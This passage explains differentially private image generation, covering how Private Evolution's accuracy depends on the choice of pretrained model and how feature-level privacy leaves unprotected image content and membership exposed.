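The choice of pretrained model matters much more. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Gong and colleagues varied the public categories used for pretraining. Private Evolution reached 67.7% accuracy with 50 categories matched to the private images, 54.7% with all 1,000 and 52.6% with 50 random ones. Private Evolution's scores in the main comparison also benefit from a generator about 70 times as large as the benchmark's diffusion networks. A later extension, Sim-PE, replaces the pretrained model with a simulator, such as an avatar generator or computer-graphics software. This could help where a good simulator exists but similar public photographs do not.

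### Protecting only chosen attributes

Feature-level privacy reduces the damage from noise by narrowing what the guarantee covers. Ordinary differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about an entire training image, including whether the image was in the dataset. Feature-level privacy protects only attributes the designer chose in advance, so the model can learn the rest of the image with less noise or none.

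The same ε then offers less protection. Under a feature-level guarantee, a model trained on pictures of bedrooms could reproduce the unprotected parts of a room, such as its layout and furniture, closely enough for the owner to recognise it. The model could also reveal that the picture was in the training set. Someone may even be able to infer the protected attributes from the unprotected parts. For example, hiding a patient's diagnosis does little good if the rest of the scan still shows the tumour. The approach suits data where the sensitive attributes are known and easy to separate from the rest, which is hard to establish for faces or medical scans.
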